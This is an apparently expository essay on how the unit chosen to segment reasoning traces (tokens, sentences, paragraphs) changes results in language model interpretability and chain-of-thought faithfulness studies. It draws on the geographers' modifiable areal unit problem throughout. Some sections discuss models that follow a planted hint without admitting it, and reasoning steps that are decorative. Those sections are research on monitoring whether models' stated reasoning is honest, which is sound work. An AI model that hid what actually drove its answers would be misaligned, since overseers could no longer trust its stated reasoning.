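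Charles Gehlke and Katherine Biehl published an early demonstration of the scale effect in 1934. They found a correlation of −0.50 between juvenile delinquency and monthly rents across 252 census tracts in Cleveland. When they merged the tracts into 25 larger areas, the correlation was −0.76.

Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, who named the problem in 1979, showed that changing the borders alone can change a correlation substantially. Across the 99 counties of Iowa, the correlation between the Republican vote and the share of older residents was 0.35. They then grouped the counties into six regions in several ways. The correlation was 0.27 for the congressional districts, 0.63 for a plan proposed by Democrats, and 0.86 for a division into urban and rural types.

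Merging small units into larger ones tends to strengthen correlations because local differences that had obscured the relationship between two variables partly average out. In Washington, D.C., Wong found that the standard deviation of the non-white share of residents fell from 0.344 across 433 block groups to 0.327 across the 188 tracts that contain them.

Averages can also change with the unit. Non-white residents made up 69% of Washington's population, but the average of the tract percentages was 72% and the average over 27 zip codes was 56%. Wong counts the gap between tracts and zip codes as a zoning effect. Since there are seven times as many tracts as zip codes, some of the gap is probably a scale effect.

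The average over zip codes can differ from the citywide figure by 13 points only if population and racial make-up are related across zip codes. In *S-maup*, Duque, Laniado and Polo (2018) simulated maps of up to 900 areas, merged the areas at random into larger regions, and compared the results with the original values. For each map size, the mean differed significantly in at most 0.12% of the cases they tested, while the variance often changed a great deal. Because the regions were random, a region's size had little to do with its values. In traces, size and value are probably related, as they are in Washington, because a long unit has more room for an error than a short one.

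### The ecological fallacy

A correlation across groups can also differ from the correlation across their individual members. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) compared the two using 1930 US census data on people aged ten and over.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
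| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

People born abroad were more likely to be illiterate, yet states with more of them had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants mostly settled in states where few native-born people were illiterate. Robinson points out that a state's totals show how many people were illiterate and how many were born abroad, but not how many were both. The same totals are therefore compatible with many different correlations among individuals.

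The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from facts about their groups. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, gives the example of assuming that every part of a county has the same percentage of Hispanic residents as the county as a whole.

A researcher studying traces can make this mistake with paragraphs and sentences. Suppose they have ten paragraphs of two sentences each and want to know whether the word "Wait" goes together with errors. In five paragraphs, the first sentence contains an error and the second begins with "Wait". The other five contain neither. The correlation between errors and "Wait" is 1 across paragraphs but −0.33 across the 20 sentences, because no sentence contains both.

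Both figures are correct. The model tends to write "Wait" soon after a mistake, so the two often appear in the same paragraph but in different sentences. The paragraph figure therefore doesn't show that sentences with "Wait" are unreliable.

### Where the comparison with maps holds and where it fails

The statistics carry over well because they require only that smaller pieces be grouped into larger ones. The borders are often drawn for similar reasons too. Mennis notes that census and postal areas often follow administrative convenience and have little to do with what a researcher wants to study. A model's blank lines may likewise follow the layout of its training data. Duque and colleagues found that merging areas changed the variance less when neighbouring areas had similar values. Similarly, merging two faulty sentences loses less information than merging a faulty one with a correct one.

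Text differs from a map because it has a single order. A segmenter can merge a sentence only with the ones just before and after it, while a county may have half a dozen neighbours. This rules out many groupings, but there are still about 10²² ways to cut a trace of 124 sentences into 20 consecutive units.

The order also gives a trace a beginning and an end, which a map lacks, so the model's chance of success has a net change between them.

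Text also has meaning, so some cuts are better than others. The cut after "The side is 3.5 cm, so" splits a statement in two. If a finding disappears only under cuts like this one, the problem is more likely to be the cuts than the finding. Geographers can similarly defend borders that follow a river or a labour market, but grammar and logic give a reader of traces much more guidance about where to cut.

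A more serious difference is that errors, doubts and plans in a trace have no agreed smallest unit that could settle a disagreement between sentence-level and paragraph-level results. Robinson could check his group correlations against individual people, each of whom was either literate or not. The smallest units of a trace are tokens, but a token such as "3.5" is neither right nor wrong by itself. It becomes an error only as part of a claim about the side of the framed picture.

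Such a disagreement may not be a problem. Wong reports that some geographers think it is not, because different processes operate at different scales and should give different results. Mennis similarly argues that a result can be valid even if it appears at only one scale, although chance can also produce such a result. The "Wait" example supports this view, since the paragraphs and the sentences each show something true about how the model corrects itself. The view is less convincing when the result depends on where the boundaries fall. In the 20-sentence trace, both segmentations have ten units of mostly the same size, so a difference in scale cannot explain why one has twice as many faulty units as the other.

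### Quantities that do not depend on the cut

In *Why context should not count*, the political scientist Gary King (1996) regards the areal unit problem as a fault in the choice of statistics. He argues that researchers who want results that do not depend on borders should use statistics with that property. For example, the population of Italy is the same however officials draw its electoral districts. In US House elections, the average of the districts' Democratic shares depends on the district lines, but the Democratic share of all votes cast does not, as long as people would vote the same way wherever the lines ran.

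Several quantities in a trace behave like the national vote:

- the number of tokens, and the number of times a given word occurs;
- whether the final answer is correct;
- the net change in the chance of a correct answer from the start of the trace to the end;
- the average over all tokens of anything that has a value at each token, such as entropy.

An average of unit averages depends on where the trace is divided. Suppose a trace has one unit of 10 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.2 and another of 90 tokens with a mean of 0.6. The average over the two units is 0.40, but the average over the 100 tokens is 0.56. Moving the boundary between the units can change the first average but not the second. The chance of at least one false alarm also generally depends on the number of units, as does a product of step scores.

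Weighting by length removes the effect of segmentation only if the labels stay attached to the same words. The faulty sentence in the picture passage has 11 of the 38 words, or 29%. If a coder marks exactly those words as wrong, the figure is 29% under every segmentation. If the coder labels whole paragraphs, the two faulty paragraphs contain 15 words, and the weighted share rises to 39%, because the label also covers "First find the area." The verdicts must also stay the same, just as King's condition requires that voters do not change their votes. A judge who reads one unit at a time may reach a different verdict when the unit changes.

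King does not recommend such statistics for every purpose. A researcher who wants to know how district lines affect elections needs a number that changes with the lines, such as the gap between the national vote and the average district. Traces also sometimes need a statistic that depends on the cuts. In the three-sentence example, the net change is +0.40 under every cut, but it does not show that the second sentence lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.25. Finding that drop requires cutting the trace on both sides of the sentence.

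## Does the unit decide which parts of a trace seem to matter?

Researchers disagree widely about which parts of a trace matter. Among tokens, they have singled out names, digits and even opening brackets. Among sentences, plans and expressions of doubt score highest, but other researchers removed one sentence at a time and found that it rarely made a difference. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the researchers did to the text. The choice of unit may also contribute, as may differences in models and tasks.

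### Single tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested whether one token can change a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one response to each of about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token of a response, they took up to ten possible tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and had the model write 30 continuations from each. They weighted the resulting answers by probability to get a distribution of final answers at that point. They then used a statistical model to look for change points, where this distribution shifts abruptly.

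One question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and the answers switched to Mia Sara. Other change points were less obvious, such as two in a word problem that fell on opening brackets, although the answer did not depend on the text inside.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely the model was to finish a response without sampling a token that greatly changes the distribution of answers.

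| Task | Responses with a change point | Average chance of avoiding a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (simple yes-or-no puzzles) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (open word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that chain several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
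| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 0.27 |

CoinFlip is the most stable task on the first measure and one of the least stable on the second, although the unit, the model and the responses are the same. The first measure uses only change points in the text the model wrote. The second also counts tokens the model could have written but didn't, and the small risks from these tokens add up over a long response.

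*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* also uses the term "forking tokens", but for tokens with high entropy. It analyzes more than a million tokens that the open model Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. About half of them had an entropy below 0.01, while the top fifth had more than 0.672. The paper tests whether the top fifth matters by changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Raising it only at high-entropy tokens gave much better scores than raising it only at the others, which could make the output nonsensical. Lowering it did more harm at high-entropy tokens than at the others.

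The paper also reports a training experiment. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model using every token it writes. Using only the top fifth of tokens worked about as well for Qwen3-8B, and for Qwen3-32B it scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 than using all of them. Using only the other four-fifths did much worse.

These results show that high-entropy tokens matter as a group, but not that any particular one affects the answer, since some may reflect only a choice of words. The two studies therefore use the same name for tokens that may differ.

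### Three methods for sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose sentences as a unit between tokens and paragraphs. They argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match the steps that a language model identifies, while paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps.

The study examined 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. About 33% were calculations, 16% were plans and 14% expressed doubt, a category that includes backtracking.

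Their main method is resampling, which for each sentence works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement for the sentence.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. Drop the continuations from the first set whose replacement means much the same as the original.
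4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

If p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, the importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

importance = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ. On average, plans and expressions of doubt scored higher than calculations and recalled facts.

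Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older method on the same traces. They stopped the model after each sentence, forced it to answer immediately, and measured how much each sentence changed the forced answers. With this method, calculations had the largest effect.

One of their examples shows why. The model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, overlooking a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this change, because it has not yet done the conversion. The decision to convert therefore counts as important under resampling, whereas forced answers pick out the calculation that follows.

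The second method examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. A model has many attention heads, and each spreads its attention over the earlier text differently. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention between tokens to get the attention between sentences, leaving out pairs fewer than four sentences apart. They then looked for heads that concentrate on a few sentences, and called these heads receiver heads. Receiver heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and very little to calculations.

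This supports the resampling result only weakly, because the rank correlation between a sentence's attention score and its effect on later sentences under resampling averaged 0.22. Attention does not prove influence, and the paper acknowledges that a sentence's position in the trace also affects its score. Averaging over tokens also makes the score depend on the choice of unit, because one heavily attended token raises the score of a short sentence more than that of a long one.

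The third method, attention suppression, hides one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head of the model. The researchers measure how much this changes the model's probabilities for each later token, then average the changes within each later sentence. This gives a map of which sentences depend directly on which earlier ones. The map correlated positively with the corresponding map from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34.

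The finding about plans and doubts therefore rests mainly on resampling, with some support from attention. It comes from ten problems and one fairly small model. It is also an average, so many individual plans may have no effect.

### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also uses sentences as its unit, but it relies on forced answers. The experiment cuts a trace after each sentence, ends the reasoning there, and makes the model answer. As with resampling, a sentence's contribution is the change from one cut to the next. Here the change is in the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the first token of its answer.

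The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase. Every trace has such a sentence by definition, so the finding is how much larger that increase is than the others. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, the model's confidence in its final answer stayed high, even where it kept questioning that answer in the text.

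The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, usually reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, depending on the dataset, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. The analysis excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, so these figures cover only traces that clearly helped.

A further experiment changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before the boundary were changed, and in 95% when a fifth of those after the boundary were changed. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first test also removed everything after the boundary, so the model couldn't recover the correct numbers from later text.

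The size of the jump may depend on the unit. Suppose one sentence raises confidence by 0.60 and the next largest increase is 0.13, a ratio of 4.6. Splitting that sentence into two clauses that each contribute 0.30 makes the two largest increases equal, so the ratio falls to 1. If one clause contributes the whole increase, the ratio stays at 4.6. According to the paper, smaller units would probably move the boundary earlier in some traces, but testing this would have taken too much computation.

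The boundary marks where the model becomes able to give its final answer, which can come well after the decision that led to that answer. So the boundary is also not necessarily the most important sentence in the *Thought Anchors* sense. In the binary example, the forced-answer method would probably place it near sentences 34 to 41, where the model calculates 19, rather than at sentence 13.

### Paragraphs and merged paragraphs

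*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses paragraphs or merged paragraphs as its units. Its method, AttriCoT, measures how much each unit affects the exact wording of every later unit.

AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and keeps the rest of the text. The model then reads the shortened text without writing anything new, and the method records the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit. Finally, it fits a linear equation for each unit t:

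log P(unit t) ≈ γₜ + Σ βₛₜ × (1 if unit s is present, 0 if not)

The sum runs over all earlier units, including the parts of the question. The coefficient βₛₜ is the influence of unit s on unit t, and γₜ is a constant.

The paper applies this to four models and five datasets. Influence was fairly even through the middle of the traces and differed mainly at the ends. For two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, influence fell towards the end on GSM8K but rose on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions, and on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. The cap of 100 units per trace could explain some of this difference, because it makes units larger in longer traces, and removing a larger unit removes more text.

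The paper also compares AttriCoT with the suppression method from *Thought Anchors*. Each method ranks the earlier units by importance. The test then removes the highest-ranked units and measures how far the log probability of the later text falls, with larger drops scoring higher. On GSM8K, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AttriCoT scored 231 and the suppression method scored 196. The two methods use the same units but measure importance differently. However, the test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT's importance scores are estimates of these drops.

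These results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about plans, because AttriCoT's scores do not classify units by function and a unit can affect later wording without affecting the answer. For example, removing the paragraph that introduces the symbol A would make later uses of A less probable, even if the model could still find the area.

### Removing one step or many

The most direct challenge to the idea of important sentences is Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026). They studied five open models on two sets of mathematics problems and split the traces at blank lines and sentence ends, so each step is roughly a sentence.

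In one experiment, they changed a single step and left the rest of the trace in place. They deleted the step, paraphrased it, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", or replaced the model's internal activity on it with the average activity on the same step in other traces. They report that in the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model then gave the correct answer, but they do not give a percentage. They attribute this to repetition within the traces.

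In their main experiment, they removed many steps from each trace. They first dropped any step that gave away the answer by itself, then found the shortest opening stretch of the trace from which the model answered correctly in at least four of five tries. They then tried removing further steps from this stretch one by one. They left a step out only if the model still answered correctly at least four times in five and assigned the remaining text a fairly high probability. They call the remaining steps the core.

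The core contained 18% to 31% of the steps in the opening stretch, depending on the model and dataset. For OLMo-3-7B on MATH-500, where traces averaged 170 steps, that is roughly 11 steps.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. By construction, removing any step from a finished core would make it fail one of the procedure's two tests, but the same step may be unnecessary in the full trace, where other steps can replace it.

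There may also be more than one core per trace. The procedure usually found the smallest cores when it ranked steps by their measured influence, but removing steps in random order worked almost as well, with cores of 22% to 33%. For OLMo-3-7B on the other dataset, random order found smaller cores. Still, the labels are not arbitrary. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict which steps the random procedure would keep, and the probes were right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

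Of 2,808 correct traces from the 7B DeepSeek model on the larger dataset, only 938 still led to the right answer after the researchers removed the steps that revealed it. The core sizes describe only this third of the traces, and the others may depend on their steps in different ways.

### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears if the experiments are grouped by what happens to the text after the tested unit.

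| Unit | Text after the unit | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The model writes it again | Some names, digits and brackets |
| Sentence | The model writes it again | Plans and expressions of doubt |
| Sentence | Removed, and the model must answer | Calculations, often with one large jump |
| Sentence | Kept | Hardly any single sentence |
| Paragraph or larger | Kept | Effects on later wording that vary by model and task |

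Three of these experiments use sentences as the unit and reach three different results, so the unit cannot explain the differences between them. Two of the three use the same 20 traces, from *Thought Anchors*. The experiments measure different things. Rewriting the later text shows whether a sentence changes the model's final answer. Forcing an answer shows what the model can already work out. Keeping the later text shows whether the rest of the trace is sufficient without the sentence.

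Nikankin and colleagues write that changing a single token or step often has no measurable effect, but their single-unit experiment covers only steps. Bigelow and colleagues found that a single token can change the answer when the model rewrites everything after it. A small unit can therefore have a large effect if none of the original later text remains to compensate.

Results also vary between tasks and models when the unit stays the same. Bigelow and colleagues kept the model and method fixed, and the share of responses with a change point ranged from 0% to 63% across tasks. In the commitment boundary study, changing the model but not the method moved the boundary from the first quarter of the trace to around the middle or later.

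This makes it hard to compare the token and sentence results directly. "Mia" belongs to a clause that recalls a fact, and Bogdan and colleagues found that recalled facts matter less on average than plans. The results could differ because of the unit. They could equally differ because of the models and tasks, since one result comes from GPT-3.5 on a trivia question and the other from a newer reasoning model on mathematics, where a wrong fact may be easier to notice and correct.

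None of these studies varies only the unit in its main experiments. Nikankin and colleagues come closest, because they keep the traces and the way they are split into steps fixed, and change how many steps they remove. But they kept only problems that the model usually failed without a trace, so removing enough steps was bound to change the answer, which made part of the contrast they found inevitable.

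Some of the missing comparison would need little new computation. Resampling at every sentence boundary already gives a distribution of answers for most paragraph boundaries, so a researcher could compare the distributions at the two ends of each paragraph and see whether the same places in the trace still stand out. The filter that drops replacements with the same meaning would need new work, because it compares sentences and would have to compare paragraphs.

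Such a test could identify the same influential places and still change how researchers describe them. In the binary example, sentence 13 introduces the conversion and the next six prepare the formula. If all seven formed one paragraph, that paragraph might well have a large effect, but a labeller who had to give it a single function would probably call it a calculation.

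## Does the unit decide whether a trace counts as faithful?

Researchers often summarise the faithfulness of a model's traces in one score, and changing the unit can change which of two models scores higher. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides the clearest direct comparison. It tests three open models on 50 GSM8K problems and reports necessity and sufficiency for tokens and for steps.

| Model | Token necessity | Step necessity | Token sufficiency | Step sufficiency |
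|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Qwen3-8B has the highest necessity with either unit, but the other two models swap ranks. DeepSeek-R1-7B seems to use its tokens little and its steps a lot, while Qwen3-0.6B shows the opposite pattern.

Basu and Chakraborty also combine the two step measures into one score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). They call reasoning "genuine" above 0.4, "decorative" below 0.15 and "scaffolding" in between. Measured by steps, DeepSeek-R1-7B (0.66) and Qwen3-8B (0.75) are genuine, and Qwen3-0.6B (0.08) is decorative. Applying the same formula and cut-offs to the token figures would change all three labels. DeepSeek-R1-7B (0.06) would be decorative, and Qwen3-8B (0.39) and Qwen3-0.6B (0.19) would be scaffolding.

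### Random baselines and win rates

The main part of *ICE* tests explanations of a model's prediction. An attribution method first ranks the tokens of a text by how much they seem to matter. The test keeps the top 20%, deletes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

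In one example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positivity score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty text. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

That number means little alone, because other tokens might have done as well. The test therefore also computes retention for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these random sets that the chosen tokens beat. Beating 46 of the 50 gives a win rate of 92%. A rate near 50% means that the attribution method did no better than chance.

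The baseline matters for traces too. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with the raw scores of an older framework, ERASER, in 120 step-level configurations. The two measures gave different results on whether the units were necessary in 44% of configurations, and in 92% of those, only the raw score indicated that they were. Removing any text usually harms the output, so a raw score can make units look necessary when they aren't.

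Win rates also depend on the unit. In a five-step trace, 20% is a single step, so a random draw picks the same step as the attribution method one time in five. Ties don't count as wins, so the expected win rate can't exceed 80%. With 20 tokens out of 100, such ties almost never happen.

### How much the comparison shows

Basu and Chakraborty call the step-level results preliminary. With 50 problems, the margin of error on each score is at most about 0.14. Chance could therefore explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, but not the gap between 0.13 and 0.80 for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

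A bigger problem is that the two tests seem to differ in more than the unit. The step test deletes or keeps random subsets of steps and queries the model again, without using an attribution method to pick important steps. If the token test follows the main part of *ICE*, it scores tokens picked by such a method. A necessity of 0.13 would then mean that the chosen tokens did worse than random ones, possibly because of the attribution method. The main experiments also take their tokens from the input, such as a film review, and the appendix with the GSM8K results does not specify whether its tokens come from the trace or the question.

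The high step score for DeepSeek-R1-7B has some outside support. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 frontier models. The necessity scores for the 32B and 70B versions of DeepSeek-R1 were 91% and 93% on 500 GSM8K problems. They did not test tokens, so their results cannot confirm that the unit caused the reversal.

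The study does allow a comparison between one sentence and the whole trace. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 55 points more accurate with written reasoning than when it answered directly, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. The study found that the trace helped a lot but any one sentence helped little in 6 of 22 model-task pairs. It concludes that the specific steps are interchangeable.

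Repetition within the trace could produce the same result, and the model may also redo the missing work when asked again. DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered its answer 93% of the time when given a single sentence, which is hard to explain if it used only what that sentence contained.

### More checkpoints, lower scores

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests models by intervening on their reasoning, offers a cleaner comparison. Its faithfulness measure requires a response to keep a consistent stance across its parts. The standard version checks three large parts (the reasoning, the explanation and the answer), while a pilot version checks every step.

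| Model | Large parts | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.46% | 30.70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.29% | 47.17% |

Both scores fall by more than 25 points, but Qwen3-32B stays ahead. According to *RFEval*, the fall is mechanical because one inconsistent step fails the whole response. If a response had a 95% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it would pass all of them 86% of the time with three checks and 60% of the time with ten.

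The rank correlation between the two versions is only moderate, about 0.57 for the Llama model and 0.68 for Qwen3-32B. The mechanical effect alone would not lower these correlations if every response had the same number of steps. When the number of steps varies, a long response can drop below a short one in the ranking simply because it has more chances to fail.

### Where the unit enters step-level tests

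*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later tests. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and split the traces into sentences automatically. In one test, they cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest again. If the answer rarely changed, they took this as a sign that the model had settled on it before finishing its reasoning.

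Each test's score is the area over a curve that shows how often the model keeps its original answer at each point in the trace. A higher score means the model depends more on the trace. With truncation, scores ranged from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on algebra problems. Adding mistakes gave 0.07 and 0.52 on those two tasks and ranked all the tasks in almost the same order.

The traces averaged four sentences, so a mistake in one sentence affected about a quarter of the reasoning. In the 144-sentence traces of *Thought Anchors*, it would affect less than 1%. A fall in one-sentence scores since 2023 could therefore result from longer traces, even if models rely on them as much as before.

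**The true-thinking score.** Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, also use sentences. They force the model to answer straight after a sentence and record its confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace. They do this four times, with the sentence intact or altered, and with the earlier text intact or altered:

score = ½ (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄|)

The first difference is the effect of altering the sentence when the earlier text is intact, which measures necessity. The second is the effect when the earlier numbers are wrong, which measures whether the sentence can support the answer without them. For example, if altering the sentence lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when the earlier numbers are wrong, the score is ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. A test of necessity alone would measure only the 0.02 drop.

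Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH competition problems, this applies to nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B.

The unit affects these shares partly because any cut-off can class two neighbouring sentences as decorative when they are treated as separate units but not when they are combined into one. A model that writes shorter sentences may therefore seem to have more decorative steps.

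Second, how the text is split can determine how the test changes it. The test changes each number in a sentence by up to 3 and deletes any sentence without numbers. In the picture passage, it would delete "First find the area." If that sentence were joined to the next one, which contains numbers, the test would keep those words and change only the numbers.

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject and measures the fall in the log probability of the original answer. The model rewrites the later steps for the regenerated score, while the originals stay in place for the static score. A third score is based on removing the step and everything after it. The score for a trace is the average over its steps.

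Before faithfulness training, Mistral-7B's three scores were 1.04, 2.05 and 2.91 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 1.16, 1.10 and 3.95 on GSM8K. All three scores use the same unit, so the differences among them come from how the test treats the text.

Static scores are often low because a later step can override a replaced one. Swaroop and colleagues note that if the model calculates its answer in the last step, replacing an earlier step has almost no effect. The average then depends heavily on the number of steps. If a trace has four steps, and replacing the last causes a fall of 4 while replacing the others has no effect, the average is 1. If a finer segmenter splits the same trace into eight steps and one step still causes the whole fall, the average is 0.5.

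Truncation scores can change with step size even when every step contributes equally. Suppose a trace has four steps, and each adds 1 to the log probability of the answer. Cutting the trace before step 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the log probability by 4, 3, 2 or 1, an average of 2.5. If the steps are merged in pairs, the only cuts are before steps 1 and 3, which lower it by 4 and 2, an average of 3. The score rises because the cut that removes all the reasoning now makes up half of the average instead of a quarter.

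In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupt one step, remove everything after it and measure how much the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. They exclude the first step and call the step with the largest average fall the *reasoning horizon*. It came 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, at step 5 of 6 on GSM8K.

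With six steps, each step is 17% of the trace, which is wider than the reported range. If the same traces had three steps, each twice as long, the original step 5 would be part of the last one. The horizon would then probably be at the end of the trace, with no reasoning after it.

### Tests that one sentence can settle

Some faithfulness tests don't require splitting the trace into units. A hint-admission test adds a clue to the question that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the researcher checks the trace for a statement that the clue influenced the answer. One sentence can be enough to decide the result, even in a trace of 200 sentences.

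In a step-level average, that sentence is one unit among 200, and deleting it may have no effect, because the clue is still in the question and the model can follow it again. The sentence that makes the trace faithful in the first test could therefore count as decorative in the second. Both verdicts can be right, since the first test measures disclosure and the second measures influence on the answer.

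The length of a trace can change the result of a hint test, even though changing how the trace is divided into units can't. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of mentioning the hint, about 40% of 50-sentence traces would mention it, compared with 87% of 200-sentence traces.

Two tests of the whole trace can also disagree. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes traces that fail a hint test because they don't mention the hint, and replaces each one with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace counts as faithful under this second test, because the model needed it. The paper argues that a trace can contribute to an answer without mentioning the hint. Both tests use the whole trace as the unit, so any disagreement comes from their definitions of faithfulness.

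### How much other choices matter

Even researchers who use the same test can get different results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open models changed its answer to match a hint. He then used three classifiers to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

- A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
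- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models for the cases they missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The ranking of models changed too. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Most of the disagreement was over how much a trace must include to count as acknowledging the hint. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, the patterns and panel accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that it accepted. For example, a trace can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for B on other grounds.

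This experiment varies the classifier but keeps the unit fixed, since each classifier gives one label to a whole trace. The amount of text the classifiers read may have varied slightly, because the panel read at most 4,000 characters of each trace.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, also keep the unit fixed. They gave Qwen3-4B invented facts to look up in sequence and had it state one name per step, so it is clear where each step is. Changing the name in the text produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the model's internal activity on the name, while leaving the text unchanged, did so in 76.9%.

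| What the study changed | Case | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit, and probably other things | *ICE*, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 13% | 80% |
| Unit | *RFEval*, Qwen3-32B | 47% | 73% |
| Deleting or replacing tokens | *ICE*, Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 86% |
| Classifier | Young, all models | 70% | 83% |
| Classifier | Young, Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| Changing text or internal activity | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, Qwen3-4B | 77% | 88% |

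The scores measure different things, and the Llama-3.2-3B case is the largest of 28 gaps, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. Still, the unit can matter about as much as other choices researchers make. It appears to matter much more only in the *ICE* comparison, which is also the least controlled.

### A measure that adds up across steps

If a score for the whole trace is the sum of its step scores, it might seem that the cuts no longer matter. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, published a measure with this property in November 2026. It starts from the total dependence within a trace:

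D = Σ I(stepᵢ ; earlier steps | question) + I(answer ; all steps | question)

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one piece of text helps predict another. A language model draws a graph of which earlier steps each step logically needs. D₂ is the dependence that those steps explain, and D₁ is the additional dependence on other earlier steps. Unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), the share of dependence that the stated logic does not explain.

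The contributions do add up, but each one depends on where its step begins. Suppose a step has two halves, B and C, and H is everything before it. As one step, it contributes

I(B, C ; H) = I(B ; H) + I(C ; H | B)

with every term also conditional on the question. A cut between the halves makes B one of the earlier steps for C, and the two contributions become

I(B ; H) + I(C ; H, B) = I(B ; H) + I(C ; H | B) + I(B ; C)

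Splitting the step therefore raises the total by I(B ; C), the dependence between the halves, which the measure left out while they were one step. A split can never lower the total. Unlike a vote in King's national total, a piece of text contributes a different amount when the boundary between steps moves.

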